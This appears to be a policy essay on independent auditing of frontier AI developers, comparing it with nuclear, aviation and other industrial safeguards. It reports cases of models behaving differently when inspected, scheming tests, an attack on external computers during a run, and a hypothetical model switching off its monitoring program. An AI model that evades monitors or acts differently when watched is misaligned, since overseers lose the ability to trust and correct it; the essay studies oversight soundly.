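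Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can appoint independent experts to evaluate a model. It can also order the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, and can fine developers that don't comply. The experts' findings can therefore reach an authority outside the developer that has the power to act on them. But such an order applies to models on the European market, so it would not have stopped a training run or an internal test like the one in July.

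As enacted in 2025, California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks, but lets them choose the assessors. It also protects safety staff at frontier developers, like Korbak, from retaliation if they report a serious danger to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, or someone at the company with the power to address it. Outside evaluators are not among these recipients, so an employee who tells METR about the same danger can't count on the same protection.

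## Whether the industrial safeguards can work for AI

Evaluators of AI developers lack several protections that auditors in older industries have, such as a regulator that routinely acts on their findings. An obvious remedy is to copy those protections. The argument for doing so has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Auditors of AI developers face the same kind of cost and schedule pressure as auditors in high-hazard industries.
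2. The industrial safeguards reduced that pressure, or its influence on what auditors reported.
3. The conditions that made the safeguards work exist at AI developers, or someone can create them there.
4. AI developers should therefore adopt the safeguards.

The conclusion also depends on a safeguard preventing enough harm to justify the delay it causes. This is easier to accept for a reporting line to the board, which adds little delay, than for a veto over every release.

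### How similar the pressure is

AI evaluators face similar pressure. A halt is expensive, the developer chooses the evaluator, and METR and Redwood admitted that worry about future access affected how they wrote their report on OpenAI. The pressure may be stronger than in nuclear power, where operators mostly don't compete for the same customers. Boeing is a closer comparison because it competes for customers, as AI developers do. Pressure on its certifying engineers continued after Congress banned it.

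The evidence that the safeguards worked is uneven. The Gujarat experiment supports changing how auditors are chosen, paid and checked, but only if all of these are changed together. The Navy's record under SUBSAFE is impressive, but nobody can separate the effect of independent technical authority from the effects of everything else that changed. A dangerous industry's use of a safeguard is therefore a weak reason to copy it, unless someone can explain how it would work at an AI developer.

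*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) describes three views on how closely AI liability rules should follow those of high-risk industries. Some think existing controls need only minor adjustment. Others have tried hazard-analysis methods from aviation and medical devices on machine learning, and found that the methods reveal hazards but need continuous monitoring after release. A third group would match each rule to the type of harm it handles best, and Kierans and colleagues lean towards this view.

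The safeguards for audits depend on different conditions. An evaluator can report to the board even if nobody has agreed on what makes a model safe. But if a release requires her signature, she needs to know what she is certifying.

### Criteria an auditor can enforce

Brundage and colleagues found no generally accepted criteria detailed enough for auditing frontier AI. Laws mostly require developers to have some kind of safety policy and set few rules on how safe the models must be. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, acknowledges that tests for dangerous capabilities have no technical standards, so results from different assessors are hard to compare.

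One substitute is to audit a company against its own promises. *Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, a paper from the research organisation GovAI, proposes that outsiders check whether a developer follows its published safety framework. This gives the auditor written criteria immediately, but a company can pass by promising little. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to apply industry best practice as well. They also mention a proposal for governments to set a maximum level of risk in certain areas and let private bodies decide how to stay below it. Nuclear quality assurance is divided similarly, with broad duties in Appendix B and details in industry standards.

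Even an agreed limit is of little use without a reliable way to measure risk. Unlike a weld, an AI model may change its behaviour when it is inspected. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (2026) that researchers at Transluce found frontier models behaved differently depending on the user's apparent identity. The effects were small on average, but models tended to answer AI company employees more cautiously. Older models' written reasoning sometimes showed that they had recognised the person, but newer models' reasoning no longer does, which makes the problem harder to detect.

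Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors need to sample a model's behaviour when it doesn't detect that it is being observed. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objected that random sampling doesn't help people anticipate new problems.

Criteria are easier to write for ordinary controls, such as a rule requiring a working monitor on every run in which a model can use tools.

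### Experts without ties to developers

Brundage and colleagues estimated that only a few hundred people worked full time on outside safety assessments of frontier AI, and that Apollo Research had about 15 to 20 staff. If Apollo has not grown since, the six people it is sending to OpenAI are 30% to 40% of its staff. Chiodo argues that an audit team needs a counterpart for every role on the development team. Few evaluators could staff such a team for even one company.

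Many people with the right skills hold shares in AI developers, often because they used to work for one. Shares in a private company can be hard to sell quickly.

Large consulting firms have more staff but different business ties to AI developers. Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for its evaluation, and the two already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

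Brundage and colleagues suggest ways to use experts with ties to the company without letting them control the audit. The lead auditor would hold no shares in the company. A recent employee could work under the lead auditor on a narrow technical question, and everyone involved would disclose their shares. Brundage and colleagues also suggest training academics, including graduate students, to do some of the work. Older industries don't insist on complete separation either. INPO and SUBSAFE both borrow people from the organisations they check, but the audited site doesn't choose the team.

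Evaluators who spend months inside a company can form new ties to it. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, called giving evaluators a place alongside employees "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Chiodo shares this worry but also thinks auditors need access to people more than to documents. Both points seem right, but they conflict. Replacing team members regularly would help, but few replacements are available.

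### Findings that stay valid

A nuclear operator can audit a maintenance department every two years because the department changes slowly. At an AI developer, a finding can become outdated even if the model stays the same, because engineers may give the model a new tool, relax a filter or change its instructions. A finding about the public product may also be of little use in assessing a more capable model that only employees use.

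Brundage and colleagues would have auditors check different things at different speeds:

- They would examine slow-moving matters, such as safety culture and who may approve a release, once or twice a year.
- A training run, a release or a serious incident would trigger a separate review.
- Software would continuously monitor the fastest changes, such as the behaviour of the deployed system.

Each finding would list the conditions it depends on, so readers could tell when it no longer applied. Similarly, an aviation company must seek an amendment to its approval when certain changes mean it no longer meets the requirements.

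The auditor should decide which changes to an AI system invalidate an earlier audit, because a developer with a launch date has a reason to call its latest change minor. The auditor should base that decision on a record of changes that the developer can't edit. There is no consensus yet on which changes should count. If every new instruction to the model invalidated the audit, its findings would be out of date within a week, but if only a new model did, the developer could change almost everything around the old one without another audit.

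### A regulator behind the auditor

In Gujarat, honest audits reduced pollution mainly at plants whose operators expected the regulator to act. In the United States, the White House Accord signalled that there would be no government regulation for now, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). The European Commission has stronger powers, but only over models on the European market.

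Insurers could provide some of the missing pressure for accurate inspections. After a boiler explosion at a German brewery in 1865, more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure boilers. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) presents this association, which became the first TÜV, as a model for AI. An insurer that pays for accidents has a reason to want accurate inspections, and it can refuse to cover an owner who ignores them. The TÜV name alone does not provide this protection. TÜV SÜD, working for Vale, certified the Brumadinho dam as stable months before it collapsed in 2019.

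AI is harder to insure than boilers because an accident could be catastrophic and there is little past data. Brundage and colleagues report that some insurers have moved to exclude harm from AI altogether. They also suggest that governments buy AI only from audited developers, at least for uses such as health and defence. That would give some developers a strong incentive to be audited, but others don't sell to governments.

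A regulator alone is not enough. Kierans and colleagues cite research on Japanese nuclear power before the 2011 Fukushima disaster, which found that formal compliance hid "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge. An AI regulator that only checked whether an audit had taken place could make the same mistake.

### A safe state to return to

When work stops in older industries, people usually know how to leave the equipment safe. A submarine can stay in port and an airline can ground an aircraft. A reactor needs cooling after it shuts down, but its operators have procedures for that.

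A training run is in some ways easier to stop, because engineers can save the model and continue later. But stopping it does not undo what the model has already done. OpenAI learned of the attack on Hugging Face days after it began. A developer that has published a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it works, can't take them back. Brundage and colleagues designed their proposal for models whose weights stay private.

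For these models, a developer can create something like a safe state by keeping an earlier version ready for customers, releasing a new one to a few users first, and cutting off its access to tools if something goes wrong. Reviews before each wider release would help because the company could still reverse the decision.

A halt at one company also does not stop its rivals. Critics of comparing AI to nuclear weapons point out that the weapons, unlike AI, involve centralised control, clear physical constraints and distinct catastrophic events. Kierans and colleagues reply that civilian reactors are a better comparison. Reactors are a better comparison, but a reactor stays in one place and its physics is well understood, so part of the objection still applies.

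### Private auditors under a supervising body

Brundage and colleagues favour mostly private auditors, supervised by the accrediting body they propose. They model that body on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the United States created to oversee company auditors after the Enron scandal. The government would give final approval to the proposed body's standards.

Brundage and colleagues favor private auditors largely for their expertise and speed. Most governments struggle to match private salaries and keep specialists, as the FAA's dependence on Boeing's engineers illustrates. Private auditors can hire faster and change their methods when the technology changes. Brundage and colleagues also worry about concentrating power. Governments will regulate AI and make national security decisions about it, so leaving audits to others prevents one institution from controlling all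 the oversight.

The proposal's weakness is that the supervising body does not yet exist, and creating one could require new laws in several countries. Until then, the proposal relies on pressure from customers, investors and insurers. Without supervision, private AI auditors could end up like the auditors in Gujarat before the experiment, whose reports the regulator barely read. Brundage and colleagues suggest, among other inspection methods, having a second auditor repeat an audit with the same access, which is close to what worked in Gujarat.

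### Public bodies for the most critical tests

*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compared nine audit systems, in fields including aviation, medical devices and company accounts. Public bodies tended to do more of the auditing where accidents could badly harm outsiders, the risks were uncertain, claims were expensive to verify and the information was sensitive. They were also more involved in industries with a few large companies, where the number of audits is manageable.

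The researchers turned this pattern into a sequence of decisions. A government would first decide how critical an audit is, then identify who has or could build the necessary staff, skills and access, and choose the auditor accordingly. For AI, they want public bodies or their appointed experts to run critical tests that need access to a model's internal workings. Private firms could handle governance audits, most security audits and standard benchmarks under public oversight. The disagreement with Brundage and colleagues is therefore fairly narrow, mainly about who should test the most dangerous capabilities in depth.

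Public testers have advantages for that work because they don't need the developer to hire them again and can obtain clearance to handle secrets about weapons. Stein and colleagues estimated that a large jurisdiction might need hundreds of staff. They scaled US aviation's 1,800 auditing posts to the size of the American AI industry in 2024, $25 billion, and got 600 to 900 posts. Scaling from medical devices gave 100 to 200. They call these figures rough because an industry's size is a poor guide to how many audits it needs. Staffing on this scale is achievable, since Britain's AI Security Institute already has more than 100 technical staff.

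However, the study describes who does the auditing and explicitly does not measure whether the audits work. Aviation and nuclear power, the industries it treats as most critical, still had the 737 MAX crashes and the reactor corrosion at Davis-Besse, and failures by the regulator contributed in both cases.

The US government has since moved towards sharing the work of testing with private companies. In February 2025 the US AI Safety Institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, selected Scale AI as its first independent evaluator. According to the company's *Scale Selected as First Independent Evaluator for US AISI*, the two would develop tests together, Scale could run them, and developers could choose whether to share the results with the institute. Scale argued that this spares governments the cost of building their own testing facilities. The arrangement may be sensible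 for standard benchmarks, but it is poorly suited to the most critical tests, because a developer can keep a bad result from the government.

### Assessments arranged by developers

The Frontier Model Forum prefers outside assessments that developers arrange to suit each case. Outsiders might check the developer's tests, apply different methods or supply expertise the developer lacks. The Forum sees these assessments as a complement to internal safety work, not a replacement for it.

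There is a good practical argument for this. Internal teams know their systems best, qualified outsiders are scarce, and repeating every test takes a lot of time and computing. A quick check of a few results may be enough for a model far from any dangerous threshold, which leaves outsiders free to test models close to one. A uniform legal requirement could waste outsiders' time on harmless models, or commit everyone to tests that researchers later find flawed.

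But the developer also judges how close its model is to a threshold, and schedule pressure can affect that judgement. The Forum's members are the companies that would have to pay for stricter audits and wait for them. Assessments could remain flexible if someone other than the developer decided when a model needed assessment and who should do it, and the assessor chose the methods.

### Audits with immature methods

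Some critics doubt that any auditor can reassure the public yet. In July 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute criticised research on "scheming", in which a model secretly does things its developers don't want. According to Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?*, the institute complained that many tests relied on anecdotes, lacked control conditions and led to exaggerated conclusions. It compared the tests to 1970s research that overstated how well apes could use sign language. Researchers who run the tests replied that deliberately provoking the worst behaviour shows what a model can do, even if it doesn't prove the model will do it in ordinary use.

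The problem remained in September 2026. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very difficult to ensure that test results are very informative outside the specific settings of the test. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, said evaluations were becoming less accurate as the systems became more complex. A clean audit could therefore do harm by making a release look safer than the evidence shows.

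The immaturity of testing methods is a better argument against certifying models as safe than against auditing them. A model that passes an unreliable test may still be dangerous, but an evaluator who watches a model break into a real company's computers has found a problem, even if her test was crude. Immature methods can also cause false alarms, particularly if researchers designed a scenario to provoke bad behaviour, so someone needs time to investigate a finding before the company acts on it or dismisses it.

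### Five days before a launch

Suppose a developer plans to launch a model on a Monday. On the Wednesday before, an outside evaluator finds that the model switched off a monitoring program in six of 200 test runs (3%). The company's engineers suspect a mistake in the test environment. Checking will take ten days, so waiting for the answer would delay the launch by five days, at a hypothetical cost of $5 million a day.

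The evaluator thinks there is a 20% chance that the fault is real. If it is, launching would do $500 million of harm, of which the developer would pay $50 million. The expected harm is $100 million in total but only $10 million for the developer. Waiting costs the developer $25 million, so waiting is worthwhile for society but not for the developer.

If the evaluator can only publish, much depends on how quickly she can do so. Anthropic's terms with METR don't allow the company to block a report, but it can require certain redactions (Infobae, *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado para auditar sus propios*, 2026). If she needs one day to write the report and the redaction review takes seven, the report will appear three days after the launch. If urgent findings were reviewed in two days, it would appear two days before the launch. The prospect of bad publicity might then persuade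 the company to wait, but it could still launch on Monday. She would also have to leave out details that could teach users how to disable the monitor.

A rule that requires the board to answer in writing must also block the launch until it does. Otherwise the directors could reply after the launch. If the launch is planned for Monday, the evaluator could send the directors her full findings on Wednesday, the engineers could respond on Thursday, and the directors could question both sides on Friday. The directors could then wait for the result, launch on Monday without the tools that make the fault dangerous, or launch as planned and sign a statement of their reasons. A false alarm might require only a meeting. But directors may trust the managers they know over an outsider, and having to sign a rejection is a weak deterrent unless a regulator gets a copy.

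If the evaluator's signature is required, the launch doesn't go ahead on Monday and nobody has to argue for stopping it. In four out of five such cases the alarm is false, and the company loses $25 million without preventing an accident. Five delays would cost $125 million and prevent, on average, one accident costing $500 million, so on these figures the delays are worth the money.

But all the pressure now falls on her, and the company will ask what would satisfy her. Suppose the engineers make a repair and the model then completes 100 runs without a failure. If the failure rate were still 3%, this would happen only about 5% of the time, so the repair has probably helped. But if the rate were now 0.1%, 100 clean runs would happen about 90% of the time, and at that rate customers would still see about 1,000 failures in a million runs a day. Without a written limit, she can't say whether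 that is acceptable, and any number she chooses will look arbitrary.

Who chooses the next evaluator also matters more when a signature is required. If the developer chooses, it can replace an evaluator who refuses to sign with one who signs more readily, as Vale did when Tractebel refused to certify its dam. An evaluator may also fear a lawsuit whether she signs or refuses. Brundage and colleagues warn that this fear may lead auditors, who have far less money than developers, to turn down the riskiest work. They propose limited legal protection for auditors who follow good practice. The developer would also need a way to appeal a refusal, preferably to a public body with technical staff and no interest in the launch date.

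Each of these arrangements would cause less delay if the evaluation started earlier. If the evaluator had found the fault on the previous Friday, ten days before the launch, the investigation would have finished on launch day without delaying it. *Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* leaves companies to decide when a review takes place and how its findings affect deployment. They could decide both before setting a launch date.
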